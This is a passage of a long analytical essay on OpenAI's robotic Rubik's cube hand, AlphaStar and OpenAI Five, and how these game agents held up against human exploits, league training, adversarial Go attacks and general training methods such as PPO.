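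Using the same scramble every time is a bigger weakness. Exxact's *Timeline & Review of OpenAI's Robotic Hand Project* (2019), from a company that sells computing hardware, makes this criticism and argues that ten attempts are far too few to show how capable the network is. The individual results support both criticisms. The best network with the sensor cube completed 50, 50, 42, 24, 22, 22, 21, 19, 13 and 5 steps. The trial that ended at 42 was one step short of the whole scramble. The threshold for half the scramble was 22 steps, which two of the six successful trials only just reached and another trial missed by one. A threshold one step higher would have lowered the success rate from 60% to 40%, and one step lower would have raised it to 70%.

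Five of the eight failures also came between the 20th and 25th steps. This might be chance, or this scramble might have an awkward stretch in the middle. Using different scrambles would have spread out such difficulties, and the success rates could have been higher or lower.

The hand was also slow. With the sensor cube, the best network averaged 6.6 seconds per flip and 11.8 seconds per quarter-turn, or about seven minutes for the whole scramble.

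### What two successes in ten can tell

The hand solved a whole scramble in two of ten trials, but its true success rate could be quite far from 20%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to about 56%. If the true rate were 3%, the hand would succeed two or more times in ten only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 56%, the hand would succeed two or fewer times only about 2.5% of the time. For the six successes in ten at half a scramble, the interval runs from 26% to 88%. For the camera system's zero in ten, it runs from 0% to 31%.

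The number of steps completed is a better guide than these percentages because it counts all the progress made in each trial. By that measure, the sensors helped. The best network completed an average of 14 more steps with the sensor cube than with cameras alone, a difference with a standard error of about 6.

The hand can have a low completion rate even if its individual steps are quite reliable, because it has to get 43 of them right in a row. Suppose each step succeeds independently with the same probability *p*. The chance of finishing is then *p*^43, so a 20% chance of finishing gives *p* = 0.2^(1/43), or about 0.963. Under this assumption, the hand got more than 96 steps in 100 right and failed about once every 27 steps.

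The full list of trials gives a slightly higher estimate of the success rate. With the sensor cube, the best network completed 268 steps and failed eight times, or about once in 35 steps, since the two trials that reached 50 steps did not end in failure. At that rate it would finish a whole scramble about 28% of the time. With the cameras alone, it completed 128 steps and failed ten times, which implies a completion rate of about 4%, so it would usually finish none in ten trials.

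OpenAI reported in its post that the hand is much more likely to fail during the first few steps, which it attributes to the network having to adapt to the cube. The camera trials followed the same pattern, with five ending after three or four steps and the other five reaching at least 17. The assumption that every step is equally risky is therefore not quite true. Still, by this rough calculation, the hand could fail only about once in 400 steps if it were to finish nine scrambles in ten.

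### The 60% in OpenAI's post

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the hand "solves the Rubik's Cube 60% of the time", and only 20% of the time after a "maximally difficult" scramble. Both numbers match the table, but the post makes the hand look better than the table does.

Both figures come from the cube with sensors inside, but OpenAI doesn't make this clear in the post. The post includes a picture of that cube, the Giiker cube, in a row of prototypes that OpenAI describes as stepping stones to a regular Rubik's cube, and OpenAI says in a footnote that its only modification was to cut the stickers. A reader would naturally conclude that the hand achieved the 60% with the regular cube. With the regular cube, the hand completed half a scramble in two of ten trials and never completed a whole one. Irpan (2019) had assumed until he read the paper that the system got the face angles from its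 cameras. He wrote that he didn't care about the use of a solver, but did care that the angles came from sensors in the cube.

The other reason is that "60% of the time" sounds like the rate for an ordinary shuffled cube, and 20% like the rate for unusually hard ones, when 20% is closer to the ordinary rate. The 43-step test used an ordinary random scramble, and 60% is the rate for the first half of it. That half has eight moves, seven of them half-turns, which the hand has to perform as two quarter-turns each. It therefore takes 15 quarter-turns and seven flips, and 15 is the length the post gives for "simpler scrambles".

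OpenAI called the full scramble maximally difficult because it takes 26 quarter-turns, the most that any position of the cube can require. But according to OpenAI's paper, only about three of the cube's 43 quintillion positions need that many when solved by the shortest route. A random scramble almost certainly needs fewer, so the hand's 26-turn route was almost certainly longer than necessary.

Scrambles that need only 15 quarter-turns are very rare. The first turn can be any of 12 (six faces, two directions), and each later turn can be any of 11, leaving out the one that undoes the previous turn. That allows about 5 × 10^15 sequences of up to 15 turns, so at most about one position in 8,000 is that close to the solution. A person who shuffled a cube properly and handed it to the robot should have expected a success rate of about 20%, or about 4% if the cube had no sensors.

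Even Irpan, a specialist who had read the paper, gives 60% as the success rate for "average scrambles" in the review. OpenAI correctly stated further down the post that the 60% applied to scrambles requiring 15 rotations. It also disclosed the failures, and a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, *🎲🤏🏾* (2019), quoted the sentence with both percentages on the day of the announcement.

OpenAI also pointed out that if the hand drops the cube, someone can put it back and the network will carry on. This makes the system more useful than a 20% success rate suggests, but someone has to be there to do it, and the test counted a drop as a failure.

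### Marcus's list and the press

Four days after the announcement, Gary Marcus posted a table on Twitter that compared OpenAI's statements with what the system did. Exxact counted seven criticisms in it and thought that three of them were the same point about the solver. Wiltz (2019), in *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community*, reported the main objections:

- An existing algorithm, and not the trained network, worked out the solution.
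- The hand succeeded only 20% of the time on the hardest cubes.
- OpenAI hadn't shown that the skill carried over to other objects.
- OpenAI had modified both the hand and the cube.

Marcus called the work itself impressive and suggested a different title, "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning".

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he was saddened by "bad faith criticism", as The Next Web reported, and Marcus answered that he had been puncturing hype for 30 years. Wojciech Zaremba, who led the robotics team, responded to the objections one at a time. On the sensors, he replied that OpenAI had results without them, and that these were weaker because they were limited by the vision system, which should be possible to improve. Marcus then wrote that without sensors the success rate on a fully scrambled cube had been zero. According to Wiltz, Zaremba replied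 only, "Not true Gary."

Marcus's number appears in OpenAI's table. Zaremba may have meant that the hand had succeeded on another occasion, which is quite possible at a success rate of about 4%, but in the published evidence all ten trials failed.

Users of Reddit's machine-learning forum were also divided. The most popular comment on the thread called Marcus's summary "much more misleading than the blog post". Another commenter argued, more convincingly it seems, that seeing what the object is doing is a fundamental part of handling it, so the Bluetooth results showed that manipulation would have worked if the vision had.

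Journalists did misunderstand the work, as Marcus feared. The Washington Post reported in its headline that the hand had learned to solve the cube "on its own", just like a human. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI uses new simulation technique to teach a robot* (2019) credited the hand with having "figured out how to unscramble the tiles" without human instructions. Some articles meant to correct the misunderstanding also contained errors. Wiltz wrote that OpenAI had taught an AI the rules and methods of solving a cube, which it had not done. The Next Web explained the role of the solver correctly but gave the training time as more than 10,000 hours rather than about 13,000 years. Greg Brockman said on Reddit that OpenAI had been contacting outlets to correct inaccurate stories.

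Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, whom OpenAI thanks for comments on a draft of the paper, was milder. He told Wired that he wouldn't call the result total hype, but that people would watch the video and expect the hand to shuffle cards next, which it was not about to do. A more accurate title wouldn't have prevented this misunderstanding. People judge a robot's ability by what a person with the same skill could do, and a person who can turn a Rubik's cube with one hand can also shuffle cards.

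### The title, the solver and the failures

The critics complained that the title misled people, that a hand-built component did part of the work, and that the robot hand usually failed. They treated these as one complaint, but each deserves a separate answer.

The complaint about the title is right, but it concerns OpenAI's publicity, not its result. Most people take "solving" to mean working out the moves. The post named the algorithm that did this, but the video, which far more people probably finished, was less clear. Irpan noticed that the narrator never mentions separate stages and says of the network, "We don't tell it how the hand needs to move the cube". He said this was consistent with the truth but could be taken to claim more, and he believed that OpenAI had acted in good faith and simplified too much. Exxact's reviewer was less worried, noting that researchers had used the same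 language for a simulated hand and a smaller, 2×2 cube.

The complaint about the solver is much weaker as a criticism of the research. OpenAI wrote in the paper that the key problem was sensing and control, "*not* finding the solution sequence". Software has routinely found such sequences for years, and as Irpan points out, researchers had done it with reinforcement learning in 2018. OpenAI could therefore have answered the objection by replacing Kociemba's algorithm with a trained network, without making the hand any better. Irpan judged that a solver makes none of the manipulation problems easier. Exxact's reviewer connects this with Moravec's paradox, the observation by Hans Moravec and other AI researchers in the 1980s that tasks people find intellectually hard are often easy for machines, while seeing and moving are hard.

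OpenAI's table supports the same conclusion. All the networks in it received their instructions from the same solver, but the average number of steps they completed ranges from 1.8 to 26.8, so the solver did not cause the difference.

The headlines also left out the hand-built work in the simulator. OpenAI wrote in its post that automatic randomization "frees us from having an accurate model of the real world", but Irpan thought the paper suggested otherwise. OpenAI had recorded the movements of the real hand, adjusted the simulated one to match, and added simulated tendons and pulleys to make the finger joints bend together properly. On a simplified cube with only two turning faces, these improvements raised the average number of turns on the real robot from 4.8 to 14.3. OpenAI also had to bevel the edges of the simulated cube's pieces by 1.4 millimetres because perfectly square ones jammed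 too easily. In Irpan's view, randomization replaces some of an engineer's work with computing time, but a network trained in a simulator that leaves out an important force will still fail, however much the simulator varies everything else.

He was impressed by the effort put into the simulator but not by the gains from randomization. That seems a little harsh, because the network with hand-chosen ranges used the same improved simulator and still averaged fewer than two steps on the Rubik's cube. On the block task, automatic ranges did about five times as well as hand-chosen ones for equal training. The simulator was necessary but far from sufficient, and OpenAI would have been fair to claim only that the technique works with a rougher model.

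The most serious criticism of the result is how often the hand failed. It usually failed on an ordinary scramble even with sensors inside the cube, and without them it never completed one in the trials that OpenAI reported. Some critics overstated this by writing that the hand dropped the cube 80% of the time. Eight of the ten trials with sensors did end before the scramble was complete, but OpenAI also counted a trial as failed if the hand got stuck, and it didn't report how many of the failures were drops. Purpose-built machines solve a cube in under half a second, but they can do nothing else, and OpenAI's aim was to use a general-purpose hand. The 2018 block-turning work is a fairer comparison, and by that measure the progress was large.

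The argument from this demonstration to general competence is therefore partly right about what the network learned. The network did turn the cube's faces with robot fingers, which was the hard part, but not often enough for a video of a full solve to show a typical attempt.

### Robot dexterity after the cube

OpenAI closed its robotics programme in October 2020, a year after the cube demonstration, without having made the hand reliable. Zaremba revealed the closure on a podcast in 2021. He said that a lack of data had been holding the work back and that OpenAI believed it could make faster progress towards general AI by other routes.

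In 2019, Irpan left open whether richer simulators and enormous amounts of computing would eventually be enough for robot learning, or whether simulation would only ever give robots a start and they would need real-world experience to finish learning. He also thought it wasteful to leave real data out of the training when even a little can help a great deal. Zaremba's explanation fits the second possibility better, although a company can close a team for many reasons, and one laboratory's decision doesn't settle the question.

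A few weeks before the cube announcement, four researchers at Google Brain had reported that a robot hand could learn complicated in-hand tasks from a few hours of practice on the real machine. OpenAI's paper describes one of these tasks, in which a Shadow hand moves two Baoding balls (the metal balls that people roll around in their palm). The task is probably easier than manipulating a Rubik's cube, which has faces that must line up, but it took far less practice than the 13,000 simulated years used for the cube.

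Some years later, in an essay on another reported OpenAI breakthrough, Marcus listed the cube alongside driverless cars among advances that look good at first but turn out to work only in some contexts. By his account, driverless cars have had one apparent breakthrough after another without becoming reliable enough for general use. The comparison fits the robot hand's reliability figures better than it fits the title he complained about in 2019.

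Investors have since put far more money into robots meant to work with their hands, mostly humanoids, and some roboticists have repeated the warnings of 2019 more forcefully. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks argues that these robots will not become dexterous, even though venture capitalists and technology companies are spending hundreds of millions, or perhaps billions, of dollars to train them. Brooks helped describe Moravec's paradox in the 1980s, so he has held a version of this view for a long time.

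Goldberg is more hopeful than Brooks. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that robotics was making progress and that there were good reasons for excitement, including deep learning and generative AI. But he felt a professional responsibility to bring some realism to the optimism driven by announcements from people such as Elon Musk and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang. In 2019 he had worried that viewers who saw a robot perform one skill would assume it could perform others.

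The 2019 trials suggest that a newer hand shown in a video should be tested on objects without built-in position sensors, in many more than ten trials and with varied sequences. A hand that fails about once in 35 steps, as OpenAI's did with the help of sensors, will still drop or jam the object before finishing most 43-step jobs.

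## Whether the agents' strategies held up against new tactics

OpenAI poked the robot hand with a toy giraffe, but it didn't study what would reliably make the hand fail. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five played against professionals, who study their opponents to find reliable ways to beat them. How well the agents coped depends partly on what "strategic" means in a game.

Holding up against new tactics can mean having a wide range of strategies. In StarCraft, that means being able to win with an early attack, with aircraft, or by building a big economy first. It can also mean adapting, which is noticing that the opponent is doing something unfamiliar, working out what it threatens and changing plans. People tend to have both abilities because they widen their range by adapting to whatever beats them. A trained agent can have one without the other. For example, it could learn dozens of good plans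 in training and then stick to one of them long after it has stopped working.

### MaNa's live win

MaNa's only win came in the live game on 24 January 2019, five weeks after his 5–0 defeat. The new agent, which had to move a camera, again relied on a mass of Stalkers. It raided MaNa's workers successfully, and one viewer who reviewed the replay thought it then had a much better income and a stronger army, and had more or less won.

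MaNa then loaded two Immortals into a Warp Prism, a flying transport, and dropped them in the agent's main base. The agent turned its Stalkers round to defend. MaNa lifted the Immortals out, waited for the Stalkers to leave, and dropped the Immortals again. The agent kept bringing its army back for as long as MaNa continued the raids.

A decent human player would have left a few Stalkers at home, or built a Phoenix, an aircraft that can shoot down transports. The agent instead ordered a second Oracle, which comes from the same building but can't shoot at aircraft. A commenter replying to Korzekwa on LessWrong cited the missing Phoenix as a sign of how confused the agent was. While the Stalkers went back and forth, MaNa built up a large force of Immortals. The agent hesitated when this army attacked near its second base, and lost the game.

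In *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a thread on a StarCraft forum, some posters argued about whether the agent had reacted to the raids at all. One said it had reacted "perfectly consistently, which was exactly the problem". That seems right, because the agent's response was reasonable the first time, but a person would have changed it by the third raid.

Korzekwa considers three explanations for the agent's loss to MaNa: it couldn't cope with the camera, it had trained for too short a time, or it had obvious flaws all along and MaNa had now found one. He suspects that the camera and the short training mattered most. The agent seemed worse than its predecessors at handling events on opposite sides of the map, and less willing to split its army. It had trained for seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa. The agents that beat TLO had trained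 for about as long, and they lost 94% of their league games against the ones that later beat MaNa.

But the camera agent's rating on DeepMind's internal leaderboard counts against both explanations, since it was close to the ratings of the agents that had won 5–0. If that rating was right, neither the camera nor the short training had made the agent much weaker, but it could still have had a flaw that no opponent in the league had found. If the rating was wrong, results against other agents did not reliably predict results against people. Either way, matches within the league had not exposed a problem that MaNa found in one evening.

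Even a columnist who had complained about AlphaStar's view of the whole map doubted, in The Escapist's *Human Ingenuity Beats AI's Machine Precision*, that losing this view caused its January defeat. Korzekwa also finds the third explanation hard to dismiss, because an agent learns to handle only the tactics that other agents try on it, and outsiders couldn't tell whether any of them had tried raids like MaNa's. DeepMind could have tested this explanation by having MaNa repeat the raids against the December agents, but it didn't report doing so.

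### Eleven agents for eleven games

TLO and MaNa faced 11 different agents in their 11 games. DeepMind had given the agents in its league different goals, such as beating one particular rival or building more of a certain unit, so they favoured different strategies. A poster in *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* complained that this was like playing a series against different people, and that TLO hadn't known the agents were different.

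MaNa was impressed to see different strategies "across almost every game", and TLO's five opponents used a wide variety of units and opening plans. The league as a whole clearly had a range of strategies, but no single agent showed that range. Neither player faced the same agent twice, so they could not use what they had learned about an agent against it. This makes their praise weaker evidence that any one agent's strategy would hold up against new tactics.

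DeepMind had a good theoretical reason for using several agents. It drew them from the league's Nash distribution, the mixture of agents that is hardest to exploit. If P(i, j) is the chance that agent i beats agent j, the Nash distribution gives each agent i a probability p(i), chosen to maximize the mixture's chance of winning against its most difficult opponent, min_j Σ_i p(i)P(i, j). In rock-paper-scissors, this means playing each option a third of the time. Someone who does that is still considered one player, and professionals also prepare different plans for the games of a series.

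However, the guarantee covers only the opponents in the league. If a league contained only rock and paper, the safest strategy would be to play paper every time, but that strategy would lose every game to an opponent who played scissors. MaNa's raids may likewise have been a tactic missing from the league.

By October, DeepMind had better evidence that a single agent could play in varied ways. It trained one main network for each race and used it in the online games. Vinyals and colleagues reported that even before reinforcement learning, the networks could build every unit in the game and played differently from one game to the next.

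### Odd play on the public server

The replays that Korzekwa checked for speed, which came from players who thought they had faced AlphaStar online, also showed some very strange decisions. The suspected agent trapped itself in its own base with its buildings, crowded its army into a dangerous bottleneck to reach one cleverly placed enemy unit, and kept to a plan that wasn't working. Against Lowko, a Dutch StarCraft streamer, it dropped workers into the enemy base to fight. When that game was clearly lost, it lifted its buildings off the ground, which Terran players can do to keep them out of reach.

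Korzekwa notes that game-playing programs have had such flaws since the original StarCraft, and that these flaws resemble the one MaNa exploited. The LessWrong commenter who brought up the Phoenix added that the online agents scouted little and didn't switch unit types mid-game.

These replays are a biased sample because players share games that look strange, and strangeness was one of the ways they identified the agent. The best clue, that the player never saved groups of units to a key, was unrelated to strategy, since AlphaStar could select any units directly. The replays also came from the months before DeepMind published its results, so some probably show agents that had not finished training. The same accounts were winning about 90% to 95% of their games early on, so most opponents couldn't take advantage of the oddities.

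Vinyals and colleagues checked this more systematically by comparing AlphaStar's results with the predictions of Blizzard's rating model. At each gap in rating, the agent won about as often as a human with its rating would. If it had played badly whenever a weaker player tried something odd, it would have lost more games to weaker players than the model predicts. So its weaknesses seem to have lost it no more games than a human's would, at least in single games against people who didn't know they were playing AlphaStar.

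Single games are the easy case, though, because an opponent who finds a weakness has no chance to use it again. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". Anonymity made the ratings trustworthy but also kept players from studying the agent.

### OpenAI Five Arena

OpenAI did test its agent against repeated play. It knew that clever tricks could beat its earlier one-on-one Dota 2 bot, and it wanted to find out whether the same was true of OpenAI Five. From 18 to 21 April 2019, it let anyone play the agent online in an event called OpenAI Five Arena. According to Berner and colleagues, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games, and the agent won 99.4% of them. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games in total.

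In 3,140 of the agent's 7,215 wins, the humans abandoned the game, sometimes straight after choosing heroes. Berner and colleagues counted these as wins because most of the players were losing when they quit, though a few probably had technical problems. Excluding the abandoned games lowers the win rate only slightly, from 99.4% to 99.0% (4,075 wins and 42 losses). GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives the 4,075 wins alongside the 99.4% rate, which includes the abandoned games.

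The distribution of the losses matters more than the overall win rate. One team won ten games in a row, which is almost a quarter of all the agent's losses. If teams had an independent 1% chance of beating the agent in each completed game, such a streak would essentially never happen, so the team had clearly found something that worked. The streak barely shows in the overall win rate, which averages over thousands of teams that had never tried the tactic. To judge whether an agent is exploitable, one has to look at its record against its most successful opponent.

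ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7,215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how the team did it:

- The players pushed along one of the map's three lanes, the paths that creeps follow, and avoided group fights.
- They killed the agent's creeps on the way. Buildings in Dota are much tougher when no enemy creeps are nearby, so the agent's heroes struggled to destroy the team's base.
- They used invisibility to escape ambushes, and to attack buildings and get away.
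- They bought items that do extra damage to buildings. When the agent's ancient was exposed, they destroyed it before the agent came back to defend it.

Like MaNa, these players avoided the fights the agent was best at and attacked places it was slow to defend. Early in training, OpenAI Five had a similar weakness because it relied on large group fights. The final agent could switch to collecting gold when it was behind, but the streak suggests it still had trouble against a team that wouldn't fight. It probably had little practice against such teams, since its training opponents were copies of itself that also tended to fight in groups.

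Most of the winning teams couldn't repeat their success. The other 28 had at most 32 wins in total, and GamesBeat reports that teams with at least one win won only 24% of their games. The winners were also excellent players, and nearly two-thirds of them were in Immortal, the top rank. Greg Brockman said that the Dota community had catalogued every weakness it could find and that nobody had discovered the easy exploits that work on human-programmed bots. His claim is fair if "easy" means easy for ordinary players. He also conceded on Twitter that the scripted parts of the agent were a weakness that more training wouldn't remove, but he thought it could still learn to deal with invisibility.

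OpenAI had switched off the agent's learning for the event. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* points out that all the teams therefore played the same version and could repeat whatever had worked. People swapped ideas on Reddit and Discord, so the human side was in effect learning throughout the four days.

Letting the agent keep learning during Arena would hardly have helped. According to GamesBeat, all the Arena games with humans, including those with people and agents on the same team, added up to 10.7 years of play, about as much as the agent generated in 12 minutes of training. Reinforcement learning of this kind needs an enormous number of games to change an agent's habits, far more than the 42 it lost. The team with the winning streak needed only a handful of games to settle on a plan. An agent that learns this slowly has to encounter a tactic in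 training, because it can't learn a defence during a match or even over a long weekend.

The record against the public also doesn't mean that OpenAI Five was close to perfect play. A few weeks later, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch using the final version of its software. After two months, Rerun won over 98% of its games against the agent that had beaten OG.

### How league training looks for exploits

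DeepMind relied on its exploiters to find such weaknesses during training. The October league trained three main agents, one for each race, alongside nine exploiters. It regularly saved frozen copies of all 12 as further opponents, and had almost 900 copies by the end.

Three main exploiters played only against the main agents. Whenever an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, DeepMind saved a copy and reset the exploiter to the network that had only imitated humans. The exploiter then trained to find another weakness. DeepMind trained six league exploiters in a similar way to find strategies that no agent in the league could beat.

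Finding a weakness in a main agent helps only if the agent then practises against opponents that exploit it. Each main agent therefore played half of its games against past players, and the hardest ones came up most often. The chance that agent A would meet opponent B was proportional to (1 − P)^k, where P is the probability that A beats B and k is a positive number. A larger k favours hard opponents more strongly. If k is 2 and A beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so A plays the hardest one in 71% of these games and the easiest in about 1%. If A chose opponents at random, a rare but effective trick would come up too seldom to be worth learning to stop. Another 15% of games were against old exploiters and earlier main agents that A could no longer beat, and the rest were against the current main agents.

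Vinyals and colleagues measured what the exploiters contributed by training smaller leagues with and without them. They rated the main agents on their usual Elo scale and calculated each league's relative population performance, the share of games it would win if it and a rival league each used its best mixture of agents.

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
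| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Exploiters raised the main agents' rating by a solid 284 points, but they had a larger effect on the population figure, which rose from 6% to 62%. A league of main agents alone could perform respectably on average and still do very badly against a rival that chose its strategies well.

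Another ablation shows the same gap between average strength and reliability. Agents that trained only against the latest versions of each other reached almost the same rating as agents that also played past versions (1,519 against 1,540). But their win rate against the hardest of their own past versions to beat averaged only 46%, compared with about 70% for the other group.

There is also some evidence that the main agents in the full league became harder to exploit. The main exploiters did worse as training went on, and the main agents did better against 17 test strategies that the league had not trained on, such as an early rush with defensive cannons. Across all saved players, DeepMind counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved an exploiter, but only about 200 among the main agents.

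These results are good evidence that the main agents were robust against other agents, but they don't show how the main agents would do against a person looking for a weakness. The exploiters began as imitations of ordinary human play and had limited time before DeepMind reset them, and DeepMind's staff had thought of the test strategies. In its January announcement, DeepMind said league training finds the approaches "least likely to go wrong" and hoped it would help make AI safer. MaNa had just beaten an agent trained against the league, though the January league was an earlier version of the one DeepMind described in October.

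### Where AlphaStar's strategies came from

The league could improve strategies and choose among them, but most seem to have come from people. Vinyals and colleagues tested this by training agents with different amounts of help from human replays.

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation of humans, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation agent | 1,020 |
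| The same, with a penalty for straying from the imitation agent's choices | 1,400 |
| The same, with extra rewards for following plans from human games | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human data was worse than StarCraft's "very easy" built-in opponent, which scored 418 on this scale. Adding reinforcement learning after imitation raised the score by only 84 points over imitation alone. Most of the further gain came from keeping the agent's play close to human play throughout training. For the last step in the table, DeepMind rewarded the agent for matching a plan taken from a human game. The plan consisted of the first 20 units and buildings and a summary of what the player had later.

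Vinyals and colleagues explain why this helps. For example, an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will use aircraft badly at first and lose more often, so training will discourage aircraft before the agent finds out how good they can be. To discover this alone, it would have to take thousands of correct steps in a row by chance. Human games show that the strategy exists and can work, and the penalty and extra rewards stop the agent from giving it up too soon.

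So AlphaStar's range of strategies was largely human. The agents made some discoveries of their own, such as putting more workers on a base than professionals consider useful, and TLO said they had shown him strategies he hadn't thought of. But he also said that AlphaStar "takes well-known strategies and turns them on their head", which describes an agent that improves on human ideas. An agent that depends on those ideas may have little to go on when an opponent does something that neither the human players nor the agents in the league had tried.

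Like the test of action caps, this ablation used short runs on a single map and match-up, and an agent with no human data might have improved with more time. OpenAI Five suggests that human games aren't always necessary for training. It started from random play and trained without human replays, though people wrote its item lists and its rewards for intermediate goals.

### Planning several minutes ahead

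The best evidence that either agent learned something like long-term planning comes from Dota 2. Reinforcement learning usually discounts rewards, so a reward counts for less the longer it takes to arrive. Berner and colleagues describe this with a horizon, H = T/(1 − γ), where T is the time between actions (0.133 seconds) and γ is the number a reward is multiplied by for each step of delay. A reward one horizon away counts for about 37% of its full value. With a horizon of three minutes, a reward 12 minutes away counts for less than 2%, so the agent has almost no reason to work towards it.

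OpenAI took a skilled agent trained with a three-minute horizon and continued training it with longer ones. Its win rate against its earlier self rose as the horizon grew, up to the longest horizons tested (between six and 12 minutes), but the gains shrank. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that researchers, itself included, had generally believed such long horizons would need fundamentally new methods.

The experiment shows that training could connect an action with results many minutes later, and that doing so won games. It doesn't show that the agent foresaw those results. An agent can collect gold early because doing so helped ten minutes later in millions of training games, without representing the later stage at all. Such a habit works as well as a plan in familiar situations but may fail in unfamiliar ones, where a planner could work out that the usual move no longer helps.

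Berner and colleagues asked whether the agent meant to attack a tower or was only doing as much damage as it could in the next few seconds. They trained small extra networks to predict future events from the main network's memory, such as which buildings a hero would soon help to destroy. Training the building predictor couldn't alter the main network, so any information it found was already there. This suggests the agent may have planned its attacks, but a hero's position alone can reveal a lot about which tower it will attack next. GamesBeat reported that after Arena, OpenAI still planned to investigate how much the agent relied on large-scale decisions and how much on snap judgement.

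The agents' play also offers some evidence that they could plan. Late in training, OpenAI Five pressed its advantage when it was ahead and avoided fights when it was behind, so it could change its plan during a game, though it had practised that change many times. DeepMind reported that agents in its league learned to sacrifice two Oracles to damage an opponent's economy, accepting an immediate loss for a later benefit. After losing 5–0 to AlphaStar, MaNa said he had realised how much his gameplay "relies on forcing mistakes" and on exploiting human reactions. In the live game a month later, he won by forcing AlphaStar into a mistake that no human professional would have kept making.

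### Adversaries against Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a later, direct test of whether an opponent could learn to exploit a superhuman agent. The agent was KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. The researchers trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, much as DeepMind trained its main exploiters against AlphaStar. The adversary learned to lead KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones, which KataGo wrongly treated as safe, and then to capture the ring.

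The attack beat one recent version of KataGo in all 1,048 games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and in 973 of 1,000 when it examined thousands of positions before each move. This is relevant to the argument over planning because KataGo clearly can look ahead, but doing so did little to protect it when the network that judged the positions was wrong about them.

KataGo's developers then trained it against this kind of attack. The original adversary won only 118 of 2,000 games against an updated network that didn't look ahead, and none of 400 against one that did. But when the researchers trained their adversary a little further, it could beat the updated networks as well. It still used a ring, but had moved it from the corner of the board to the middle of one side. The researchers concluded that defending against the ring without making KataGo weaker was an open problem.

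The result weakens the case that league training made AlphaStar safe from exploits. An agent trained against an exploit can learn to avoid one form of it but keep the underlying misjudgement, so another form still works. AlphaStar's league repeated this training for weeks with many exploiters, so it may have done better than one round of repairs to KataGo. But the exploiters' success rate would also fall if the agent had learned to stop only the versions they could easily find.

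### Self-play after AlphaStar

Other groups rebuilt and modified DeepMind's league for StarCraft II, but training was slow. *TStarBot-X* (2020) reports that a single training period for the exploiters took more than ten days with DeepMind's number of steps. The researchers tried a new kind of exploiter that kept building on earlier ones, but it learned to beat the main agent too thoroughly. If its training periods were too short, the league filled with strong exploiters that all used similar strategies, and the main agent's training became unstable. A modified version that added opponents of about the main agent's strength worked better. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists further improvements to the league method from 2021 and 2024.

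Researchers have since done well in other games with hidden information using much simpler training. Earlier projects had spent millions of dollars on the board game Stratego without reaching the level of the best humans. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that far surpassed the best humans for a few thousand dollars, using self-play and a search that looks ahead during the game.

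The closest recent comparison with AlphaStar is Generals.io, a browser game in which players spread armies over a partly hidden map in real time. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for seven days on four graphics processors. They used no league of past opponents, no human games and no rewards except for winning and losing. Their result shows that real-time play and hidden information don't by themselves make a league or human data necessary. It doesn't show that AlphaStar could have done without them, because Generals.io is far simpler than StarCraft II.

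Straka and colleagues also came closer to testing repeated play than DeepMind did. Their agent spent two months on the game's public ranking and finished first in all ten weekly standings. It beat one of the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18. The first player had 256 games in which to look for a weakness and still lost 74% of them. The total doesn't show whether the 67 human wins were spread evenly or came mostly at the end, after the player had found something that worked.

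## From one skill to general competence

The agent that led the Generals.io ranking and the Stratego agent cannot play each other's games. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five were just as narrow, so anyone who takes their wins as a sign of general competence has to base that claim on how people built them.

### General agents and general methods

A general agent is one program that is good at many tasks, while a general method is a training recipe that works on many tasks, even if each program it produces is good at only one. Researchers can test whether an agent is general by giving it a task it hasn't trained on, but to test a method they have to run it on a new task and note how much they needed to change.

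In their papers, the laboratories mostly claimed a general method. Berner and colleagues put OpenAI Five's success down to scaling up existing reinforcement learning techniques, and they describe what they learned as lessons that may carry over to other complex tasks. Researchers carry lessons like these from one project to the next, but the agent doesn't. OpenAI's boldest conjecture, that its methods can solve any two-team zero-sum game that a laboratory can simulate on a large enough scale, is also about the recipe, as is DeepMind's phrase "general-purpose learning". (In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss.)

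### One algorithm for Dota 2 and a robot hand

The best evidence for a general method is that OpenAI trained both OpenAI Five and the robot hand with the same algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The current network acts for a while, and an extra output estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. The training software then compares what followed each action with that estimate. The difference, called the advantage, is positive if things went better than expected. An update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, but only by a little. In its usual form, PPO maximises the average of

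min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where A is the advantage, r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and clip keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a typical value, an action that the network used to take 10% of the time earns no further credit in that update once its probability passes 12%. This limit keeps a few lucky games from changing the network too much.

PPO's formula is not specific to Dota 2 or robot hands. The algorithm needs observations, a set of possible actions and a reward, so OpenAI could train both OpenAI Five and the robot hand on the same software, a system called Rapid.

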